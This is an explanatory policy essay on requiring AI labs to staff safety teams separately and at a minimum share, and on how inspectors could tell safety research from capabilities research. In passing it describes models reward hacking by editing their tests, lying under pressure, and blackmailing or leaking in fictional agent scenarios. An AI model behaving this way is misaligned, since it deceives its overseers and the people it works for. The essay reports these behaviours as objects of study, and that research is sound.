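# Requiring AI labs to staff safety teams separately from capabilities teams, and verifying that they do

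## What is proposed, and how the labs are staffed today

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers do two broad kinds of work. Capabilities work aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Safety work aims to find, understand or reduce the harm an AI system could do. Managers at each lab decide how many people to assign to each kind of work.

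A proposal in AI governance would take some staffing decisions away from AI labs. Each lab would have to keep its safety researchers organisationally separate from its capabilities researchers, and safety researchers would have to make up at least a fixed share of its research staff. The leading figure for that minimum is half. Someone outside the lab would check that it had met both requirements.

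It is unclear how far the labs are from meeting this requirement today. Outside estimates of the number of safety researchers at OpenAI range from 15 to about 200, even though they were made only six months apart. When a nonprofit asked the labs for their own numbers in 2026, the largest labs did not provide any.

### What research staff do

For this rule, research staff are the employees who design, run or analyse experiments on models. A frontier lab also employs many people who do none of this, such as salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and the engineers who keep the apps running. Much of the research staff's work consists of changing something about how a model learns, training one version with the change and one without it, and comparing how the two do on a set of test tasks. Changes that improve the results go into the next big model.

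The labs' job postings give a good picture of capabilities work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a review of the labs' open roles written for the research group Epoch AI, describes an Anthropic team that builds training environments. An environment is software that sets a model a task, such as repairing a broken program, and scores the result. The model attempts the task many times, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to higher scores, a method known as reinforcement learning. After enough rounds, the model can do tasks of that kind that it used to fail. A second Anthropic team builds longer and more realistic environments for models that have to act on their own over many steps. OpenAI was hiring for related work with simulators and with models that practise against themselves.

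OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss are an example of safety work. OpenAI released the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, including for harmful purposes, so OpenAI's researchers trained it further on biological and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous it could become in the worst case. They published the results. OpenAI described these tests in its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

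In these two examples, people do nearly the same work. They write tasks, train a model on them and measure how much it improves, and only the purpose differs. Some research is dual-use, meaning it makes models both safer and more capable, and this will make a rule hard to write.

When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their safety teams, it had to decide for itself what counted as technical safety research. Its examples include dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. They also include scalable oversight (ways to supervise a model whose work people cannot easily check) and AI control (ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to). The institute asked companies to distinguish this forward-looking research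 from immediate product safety, such as filters that catch users trying to get a chatbot to break its rules.

### Why critics expect safety work to lose out

Safety and capabilities researchers draw on the same payroll and the same chips. A better model can bring in customers as soon as it is on sale, while a safety project more often ends in a warning or a finding that nothing was wrong, which a lab can't sell. Critics of the labs argue that competition leads them to favor capabilities in most close decisions. A lab that moved a hundred of its best people to safety while its rivals did not would risk falling behind, even if every lab would prefer that they all did it. This is also the main argument for a binding rule over a voluntary pledge, since a rule that covers every lab removes the disadvantage of going first.

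There is decent evidence of this pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that researchers thought the leading companies were too focused on racing towards more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind.

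Evidence that the pressure has thinned out safety staff is harder to find, and most of it concerns one company. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. The first recommendation to OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also resigned and had argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

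Kokotajlo's fraction is one former employee's estimate, and people who resign or talk to reporters are not a representative sample of a company's staff. Departures also don't show whether the lab hired replacements. To show that safety work was understaffed, one would want staff counts made the same way for several years in a row, and no lab has published them.

Commercial pressure also encourages some safety work. A bank will not buy a model that leaks its customers' data, and a company facing lawsuits over what its chatbot told a teenager has good reason to pay for better filters. The critics' argument is therefore much weaker for product safety than for research on risks that no customer is asking about. A rule that counted both kinds of work alike could leave that research as small as before.

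### Two demands that can come apart

The proposal would require labs to maintain a minimum safety share (safety staff divided by all research staff) and to keep safety teams organisationally separate from capabilities teams. A lab could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

A lab can meet a required share of safety staff without separating them from capabilities staff. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers and counts 500 of them as safety staff, but places them in product teams under managers whose bonuses depend on the next launch. Another lab of the same size might have only ten safety researchers, or one percent of the total, but put them in a separate division with its own director and its own reporting line to the board.

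The share addresses the complaint that labs put too little effort into safety, while separation addresses the complaint that people who want to ship have too much influence over that effort, whatever its size. In its 2026 advice to the labs, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. More safety researchers would not fix either problem, and neither would a separate team unless it had some authority over releases.

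Putting safety researchers in separate teams would make staffing easier to verify. An inspector could start from the organisation chart and count the people in those teams, rather than having to ask what each person at the lab did all year and then decide how much of it was safety work.

### Where the figure of half comes from

The half figure is thinly sourced. Its earliest attributable statement is one clause in a news briefing of 25 October 2023, *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*. Hemmadi (2023) wrote in the briefing, for the Canadian business outlet The Logic, that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the deep learning methods behind today's models, had "previously argued the ratio should be as high as one to one". Hemmadi gave no date or occasion for the earlier argument, and no original statement by either scientist has been found.

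The sentence is also about money. It follows a demand that companies and other funders of AI spend at least a third of their budgets on safety and ethics, and the one-to-one ratio is a more ambitious version of that demand. The leading number for a staffing rule therefore began as the upper end ("as high as") of a spending proposal. No fuller published proposal for half of research staff has surfaced, so nobody has yet had to defend in print a definition of who counts or a deadline for labs to comply.

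With a one-to-one ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, half of a lab's researchers work on safety only if every researcher does one or the other. If a lab has 40 safety researchers, 40 capabilities researchers and 20 who do neither, the ratio is one to one but the safety share is 40 percent.

The one-third proposal is much better documented. It appeared in a paper by Bengio, Hinton, the economist Daniel Kahneman and others, published a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in late 2023. Mukherjee reported for Reuters on the day the paper was published, in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, that it called for companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into ensuring safe and ethical use. Hemmadi describes the proposal more loosely as a third of "their budgets",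 which would be far more than a third of research spending for a company that also pays for a sales force.

Twenty-five experts, many of them the same people, returned to the subject in *Science* in May 2024 with *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In the accompanying University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, one of them, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, asked big technology companies and public funders for "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget". She described this as comparable to what they spend on capabilities. If the other two-thirds goes to capabilities, however, safety gets only half as much. The amounts are equal if safety and capabilities each get a third and the remaining third goes to research that is neither, and in that case the one-third floor and the one-to-one ratio are the same demand. The public record doesn't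 show whether anyone meant it that way.

The one-third and one-half figures are judgements about priority. Hadfield gave no calculation for the first, and Hemmadi reported none for the second. The University of Oxford release includes an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, but that covers the whole field, including universities, so it doesn't show how any particular lab is staffed.

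Companies objected at the time to regulation in general. Mukherjee records their complaints about high compliance costs and disproportionate liability, and the reply of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do. A sharper objection to any fixed fraction is that the amount of safety work a model needs depends on what the model can do and how people use it, so there is no obvious reason why a third or a half would be the right share. However, a fraction does require more safety staff as a lab grows. A rule requiring 200 safety researchers would constrain a company of 1,000 people but have little effect on the same company at 10,000.

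A lab can devote a large share of its research staff to safety but a small share of its research budget, or the reverse. A hypothetical lab pays 1,000 researchers $1 million each and spends another $9 billion on computing power for research, for a research budget of $10 billion. If 500 of the researchers work on safety but get only 5 percent of the computing power, the lab meets a rule that half its researchers work on safety, while safety receives $950 million, or 9.5 percent of the budget. If instead 100 researchers work on safety with 40 percent of the computing power, safety receives $3.7 billion, or 37 percent of the budget. That clears the one-third floor, though only 10 percent of the researchers work on safety. Staff share will be a poor guide to budget share at any lab that spends much more on computing power than on salaries. Some proposals instead set a compute floor, a minimum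 share of computing power for safety. OpenAI set one for itself in July 2023, when it promised safety research at least 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

Bengio has since taken a position that is in tension with a staffing quota. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged AI researchers to do so. A lab can meet a quota of half only if enough safety researchers are willing to work there, and those who followed his advice would no longer count toward it.

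### How many safety researchers the labs have now

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count the people working on safety at four AI labs. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called the result a "rough estimate" and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary by Mentat, reports that Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

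According to Mentat, the counting method behind the 3.4 percent figure is undisclosed, and the column doesn't define "safety role", which could cover jobs as different as alignment research, attack testing, content moderation and policy. The figure is also a share of all employees, including sales and legal staff, while the proposed rule refers to a share of researchers. That share would be higher, but nobody outside the labs can say by how much without knowing how many researchers they employ. The reported 373 safety staff would make up half only if the four labs had about 750 researchers between them.

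The average also hides large differences between labs. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both figures are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. Mentat also cites reports, from three days after the column appeared, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce within the year. If it does so while its safety teams stay the same size, the share of its staff working on safety will fall by almost half.

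An earlier estimate was far lower. In September 2025 a volunteer listed organisations working on AI safety worldwide and estimated each one's staff in full-time equivalents, where two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The total was roughly 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022, with about 620 in technical safety research and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for technical safety staff at the labs were 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The list did not include xAI.

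| Count | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer list, September 2025 | 15 | 40 | 30 | not listed | Technical safety, full-time equivalents |
| Olson, March 2026, as reported | about 200 | about 170 with Google DeepMind | about 170 with Anthropic | 2 or 3 | People working full-time on safety, role undefined |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | teams named, no number | teams named, no number | no answer shown | did not take part | Technical safety, full-time equivalents |

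OpenAI could not plausibly have grown from 15 safety researchers to 200 in six months, so most of the difference must come from whom the two counts include. The volunteer guessed each lab's number from its research agenda and published work, and counted only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Readers objected almost immediately that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too small. The volunteer accepted that they might be, since both companies had grown quickly, and added that many other employees might spend some of their time on safety, which would make the true total considerably higher.

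Another reader made a more basic complaint, that the list counted people who work at safety organisations rather than people who work on safety. It omitted, for example, researchers who split the year between capability benchmarks and alignment methods. The list also overcounted in places. It credited one academic centre with 25 full-time equivalents, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. An inspector at a lab would face the same difficulties, and the lab would also have a stake in the result.

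By the volunteer's figures, the labs employ about one in seven of the world's technical safety researchers. If Olson's reported 373 replaces the list's 85 for the same companies, the share rises to about two in five, although this mixes two definitions. The pool is small on either count, so labs that suddenly had to hire several hundred safety researchers would probably take many of them from the outside groups that now test the labs' models.

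Job postings give another, partial view of how the labs are staffed. Denain and Hutcheson found that in early March 2026, research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. They also report that OpenAI's 21 chip-design openings were 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research.

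These job postings cannot show what share of lab staff work on safety. Denain and Hutcheson did not divide research roles into safety and capabilities. They also point out that a posting describes a job the company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that one listing for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. The postings do suggest that the labs are growing fastest outside research. Any safety share calculated from total staff, like Olson's, will therefore tend to fall as the sales force grows, even if the mix of safety and capabilities researchers stays the same.

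Counting publications has also been tried, and it works worse. One analyst used a language model to sort the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into safety, capabilities and other work. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But the analyst had missed a separate Anthropic site that carries much of its alignment research, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science that has no counterpart at the other two labs. A more serious problem is that labs seldom publish the research that improves their best models but are often happy to publish safety work, so counting publications will make almost any lab look more devoted to safety than counting staff would.

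For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe each technical safety team and estimate its size in full-time equivalents, counting each researcher and research engineer once, under their primary team. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+" for a safety centre that works on immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and "anti-scheming", and named the two people who lead the work. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and a safeguards team. Meta named two teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave no numbers, and the published table shows no reply from Google DeepMind to that question. xAI did not return the survey, and the institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety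 team.

There can be innocent reasons for the blanks, since teams merge and split, and a competitor could infer something about a lab's strategy from the size of each. Still, the institute asked for less than the proposed rule would require. It wanted only an approximate number of people, without the total research staff needed to calculate a share or records to support the figure.

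## Telling safety research from capabilities research

A minimum safety share means little until someone decides which research counts as safety. That is hard to decide because much of the work advances both safety and capabilities. In the best-known case, researchers developed the training method behind modern chatbots as alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Within a few years, the method had helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

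### Training from human feedback

A newly trained language model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions of the same kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it behave like an assistant. People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

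Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, later defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He presents it as a first step towards solving a harder problem, supervising models whose actions people cannot easily judge. Proposals for that, such as having models debate each other, relied on the same machinery. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on costly human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail later.

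An inspector would have struggled to say when OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback stopped being safety research. The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well, though a language-model prototype from the same year looked too weak to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished a language-model version in 2019. Paul Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began to apply it in products, and their work grew into a separate team.

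Christiano still thinks the work was worth doing, because researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and it is hard to interest anyone in the subtle failures of a method that nobody has tried. Christiano also thinks the work did little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Christiano's "wild guess" is that this work, together with early language-model training at OpenAI, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

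One critic in the comments under the post, Oliver, argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between OpenAI's older model GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Oliver estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and credited RLHF with at least half of it. Oliver also argued that RLHF was not bound to appear when it did, because the only other lab to build its own version was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

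Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was free, easy to use and far better than the public expected of a language model. Oliver estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Oliver guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

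None of the available evidence isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3.5 model to imitate highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, but other changes to the second model may have contributed. Oliver pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023 and which an outsider guessed had no RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

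The dispute complicates drafting a rule. Two well-informed people could not agree on the size of the effect even after the product was on the market, and an inspector would have had to classify the research years earlier. Christiano rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He asks for an argument that each project addresses an important failure, not for a blanket exemption.

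### What a rule could ask about a project

A rule could classify research by the researcher's purpose, the team's name, the topic, who benefits from the result, or the measured effect on capability. This section covers the effect on capability last because it takes the most explaining and has its own research literature.

Under a purpose test, an inspector would judge work by why the researchers did it, using project proposals, planning documents and interviews as evidence. Early RLHF would pass easily, since Christiano had been writing about the idea as a route to alignment since 2015. But a sincere researcher whose work mostly speeds up AI would also pass, and an engineer who made a model much harder to hijack only because a customer had complained would fail. The test is also very easy to fake, because a team would only have to write a paragraph about risk. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart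 and colleagues, 2024) observes that researchers already have reason to describe capabilities work as safety when they apply for grants, and a quota would give labs the same reason. An inspector could make faking harder by accepting only statements written before the project began and checking them against what the team then did.

The easiest way to identify safety research is by the name of the team that produced it, because this requires only an organisation chart. The research community already does something similar. Ren and colleagues use the term "safety by association" for treating a paper from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research by default, even if it would look like ordinary capabilities work under other names. For example, Anthropic describes its four-month Fellows Program as a way to accelerate AI safety research, and more than 80 percent of fellows in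 earlier cohorts produced papers. A team-name test would count all of those papers as safety research without anyone reading them. It would leave out a researcher on a model-training team who spends the year stopping the model from deceiving its users. A lab could also cheat the test by renaming a team, and such deliberate mislabelling is a problem for enforcement as well as for definitions.

Under a topic test, the regulator publishes a list of subjects and the lab matches its projects to it. The Future of Life Institute used such a list in its survey, naming interpretability, scalable oversight and a few others. An inspector would need project descriptions and enough expertise to understand them. This test is harder to fake than a team-name test because researchers must at least work on a listed subject, but a lab can choose whichever qualifying project is most useful to its products. Lists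 also go out of date. Work on a risk that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote the list would not count, and terms change meaning. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" for work that improves a model's mathematical ability.

An inspector could classify research by who benefits from it. Customers already pay for some safety work, so a rule is most useful for the work they won't pay for. The inspector would check whether a result went into a product, to outside testers, or into a public paper. Release records are harder to invent than statements of purpose, although a lab could hold back a commercially useful result until after the count. This test can produce large errors in both directions. A strict version would exclude protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) because it wins business,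 even though it also protects people who aren't customers. A loose version would include a published trick for training models more cheaply, because it benefits every company in the industry.

Christiano has a more basic objection to counting usefulness against research. In Christiano's view, trying to slow AI down by refusing to make it better at what people want is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will hate taxes more.

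### Measuring the effect on capability

The remaining test is whether the research makes models more capable. It appeals to people who distrust labels, and the 2024 study Safetywashing did the most to popularise it. "Safetywashing" is the study's term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Ren and colleagues examined how many safety benchmarks, the standard tests for showing that a model has become safer, would give higher scores if a lab simply built a more capable model.

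They first gave each model a single capability score. To do this, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominated because of its units.

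Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled benchmark scores, each multiplied by its weight. This score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models, so a model that was good at one benchmark was usually good at the rest. Among the examples they list, scores ran from about −7.6 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

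They then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, after turning every benchmark round so that higher meant safer, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come out in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. A value of 100 percent means identical orders, 0 means no relationship, and −100 percent means that the most capable model is the least safe.

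Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 percent as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and many safety benchmarks correlated with capability about as strongly. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
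|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
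| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Correlations with the amount of computing power used in training were similar. For TruthfulQA, for instance, the correlation was 83.1 percent. Ren and colleagues proposed that machine-learning researchers define AI safety as a set of research goals that are measurably separate from general capability. They also asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with capability.

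The results count against a topic test, because benchmarks on the same topic often had very different correlations with capability. Within machine ethics, scores for knowing what is right rose with capability, while scores for avoiding flattery of the user fell. Within robustness to attack, an older test built from tricky sentences had a correlation of 81.5 percent, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. Even on the same set of questions, two common formulas for measuring calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations with accuracy of 95.5 percent and 20.1 percent.

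Research should not be disqualified, though, just because it works on a benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities. The study compares different models, while a rule would apply to individual projects. If a team reduces one model's false statements without improving anything else, TruthfulQA's 81.2 percent correlation is not evidence against that team's work. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have been bad at keeping to comparisons on a fixed model, and that follow-up work drifts back to whatever raises the score. That is a fair worry about published papers, but less of a problem for an inspector, who could insist on seeing the same model before and after the work.

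Another objection is that Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, not the size of the differences between their scores. A benchmark on which the worst model scores 70 and the best 71 can still reach 100 percent, even though a one-point gain is too small for a lab to boast about. The study also discusses slope, meaning how much the safety score rises with capability. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a short post about the study, nostalgebraist criticized how the study paired the two measures. Slope is arguably more useful to a regulator, since it shows how much apparent safety a lab could gain just by training a bigger model.

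Some properties that improve with capability also matter for safety. A more capable agent, for example, may be less likely to misunderstand an instruction and delete a hospital's records. Ren and colleagues would leave such problems to the ordinary progress of the field and have safety researchers work on those that will persist. This is sensible advice about priorities, but work on misunderstood instructions is still safety work. The negative results also need careful interpretation, because a model can do well on WMDP by being ignorant, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

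The study also left out research on transparency, trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model) and detecting unusual behaviour, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. A rule based on its method would therefore have no score for interpretability, which many people would name first as an example of safety research.

### What later studies found

A year later, much of the original team returned to truthfulness in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which separated accuracy, whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, whether it says what it believes. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many of the best models lied under pressure. By this measure, a project to "reduce false statements" is capabilities work if it teaches a model more facts and safety work if it stops the model from lying about facts it knows.

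Newer evidence on AI agents makes the correlations look less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured their general knowledge with two exams. Knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at retail tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. In a larger group of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, while the correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. The margins of error are wide enough that neither change is certain.

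Small groups of models gave especially misleading results. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A single lab may have only a handful of recent models, so an inspector could not trust this kind of analysis of one lab.

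They also found a benchmark that a model could do well on without any judgement. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that model would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. A lab that needed to show an effect on safety could pick a measure like this one.

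In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Their results support the original suspicion for some subjects. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that labs report for a commercial model, behaved more like a reasoning test. But tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of refusing harmless ones did measure separate things, and models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second.

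Desai and colleagues warn against reading too much into weak agreement among safety benchmarks, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that aren't correlated. In some of their comparisons, a benchmark's scoring method predicted its results better than its subject did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in how they measure risk. A regulator should not base a legal definition on any list of these benchmarks.

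A better effect test would copy the labs' own with-and-without experiments and let the inspector compare the results on general capability tests. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, includes a similar idea in which auditors would estimate how much a company would gain by building the capability insights from its safety research into its best models.

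This is the most expensive of the five tests, since it needs training runs, computing power and inspectors who understand both. It can also be wrong about the research that matters most, because a method's effect may appear only in larger models. An inspector who had measured the disappointing RLHF prototype of 2017 would have found little to worry about. The test would also wrongly exclude safety research that happens to make a model more useful. A lab could influence the result by choosing a small model, a short training run or a convenient set of tests, though an inspector with the raw records might notice.

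### Eight projects under the five tests

The table applies the tests to eight kinds of project. "Yes" means the project counts as safety research. Most entries are judgements about a typical project at a frontier lab, and a particular project could easily get a different answer.

| Project | Purpose | Team name | Topic | Effect on capability | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Yes in 2017, often no now | Yes, then no | Yes | No, though the size is disputed | No, mainly the lab |
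| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably yes, but no standard measure | Yes |
| Jailbreak resistance | Yes | Yes | Depends on the list | Yes | Lab and public |
| Reducing false statements | Mixed | Usually no | Depends on the list | No for accuracy, yes for honesty | No, mainly the lab |
| Detecting reward hacking | Mixed | Either | Yes | Probably no | Lab and public |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
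| Oversight of models by models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No on the usual benchmarks | Lab and public |
| Automated alignment research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably no | Lab and public |

Only interpretability and dangerous-capability tests pass all five, though both have complications. If interpretability researchers learn why a model reasons badly, their colleagues can use the finding to improve its reasoning. A test for dangerous abilities doesn't change the model, but a worst-case version like OpenAI's on gpt-oss involves deliberately training a more dangerous one.

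A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by editing the tests meant to check its code. Safety researchers study this because a model that learns to cheat its graders may go on to deceive people in more serious ways. Capabilities researchers also want to get rid of it, because a model that earns its score by cheating isn't learning to program. The two groups could write the same detector, and their lab would use it for both purposes.

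Using models to oversee other models raises a similar problem. One model checks another's work so that people can supervise answers they couldn't judge unaided. But a reliable checker also produces better training scores, which the lab can use to train a stronger model. The Safetywashing study found correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 percent between capability and the two benchmarks that researchers often used for this work. These correlations don't prove that every oversight method raises capability, but a lab can't use progress on those benchmarks to show that its method doesn't.

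Automated alignment research, in which AI agents plan and run safety experiments, may be the hardest of the eight to classify. An agent that can form a hypothesis about deception, write the code and analyse the results can probably do the same for a faster training method. The research has a safety purpose and topic, but it produces a general tool. As labs hand more of their research to agents, a rule will need to separate the experiments agents run from the work of building the agents.

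Jailbreak resistance shows the opposite pattern. It looks like safety research when judged by measured effect, because more capable models in the 2024 study were, if anything, slightly easier to trick. But the Future of Life Institute's survey classified filters against jailbreaks as immediate product safety.

The choice of test can decide whether a lab complies, even when its researchers all keep the same jobs. A lab might have 120 researchers, with ten on each of these projects and 40 on ordinary capabilities work. If we count only the entries that say "yes" or "probably yes" without conditions, the topic test gives 60 safety researchers, or 50 percent. Purpose and team name each give 50 (42 percent), measured effect gives 30 (25 percent), and the test of who benefits gives 20 (17 percent).

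### A label, a fraction or a third category

The simplest rule labels each project as either safety or not. The lab then adds up the people under each label, and an inspector can check a sample. For borderline projects, though, a small change in the description changes how the whole team is counted. The lab writes the descriptions and usually knows more about the project than the inspector does, so these projects will tend to get the label the lab prefers.

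A fractional score would soften this by giving each project a weight between 0 and 1. A team of ten with a weight of 0.6 would count as six safety researchers. The right weight is hard to determine. AI Futures Project models a rule that reserves 25 percent of a company's computing power for safety, and assumes that this safety work advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent directly on capabilities would. On that assumption, a fifth of the safety effort spills over into capabilities, which might suggest an average weight of 0.8. But nobody has measured the spillover at a lab.

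A fraction also misdescribes some research. RLHF may have done a great deal for both safety and capability, but a weight of 0.5 would give it the same score as a project that did very little for either. Even small differences in weight would be worth disputing. In the example lab, six of the eight projects fail at least one test, and adding 0.1 to the weight for the 60 people on those six projects would raise the safety share by five percentage points.

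The third possibility is to give dual-use research its own category. A project would count as safety only if it clearly passed, as capabilities only if it clearly failed, and as dual-use otherwise. The lab would report a number for each category, which would give the public more information than a single percentage does. Inspectors would spend less time on unanswerable questions about mixed projects and could concentrate on whether the clear cases really were clear. They could start with the topic, which is easy to check, and save the expensive capability experiments for the largest projects.

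The regulator would still have to decide how to count dual-use researchers. In the example lab, 20 researchers do clear safety work, 60 do dual-use work and 40 do capabilities work. If dual-use researchers count towards the total but not as safety staff, the safety share is 17 percent. If they count as safety staff, it is 67 percent, and if the regulator leaves them out of the calculation, it is 33 percent. Not counting them as safety staff would encourage a lab to drop research on oversight or reward hacking that may be badly needed, but counting them all would let it meet the minimum with the safety projects that help its products most.

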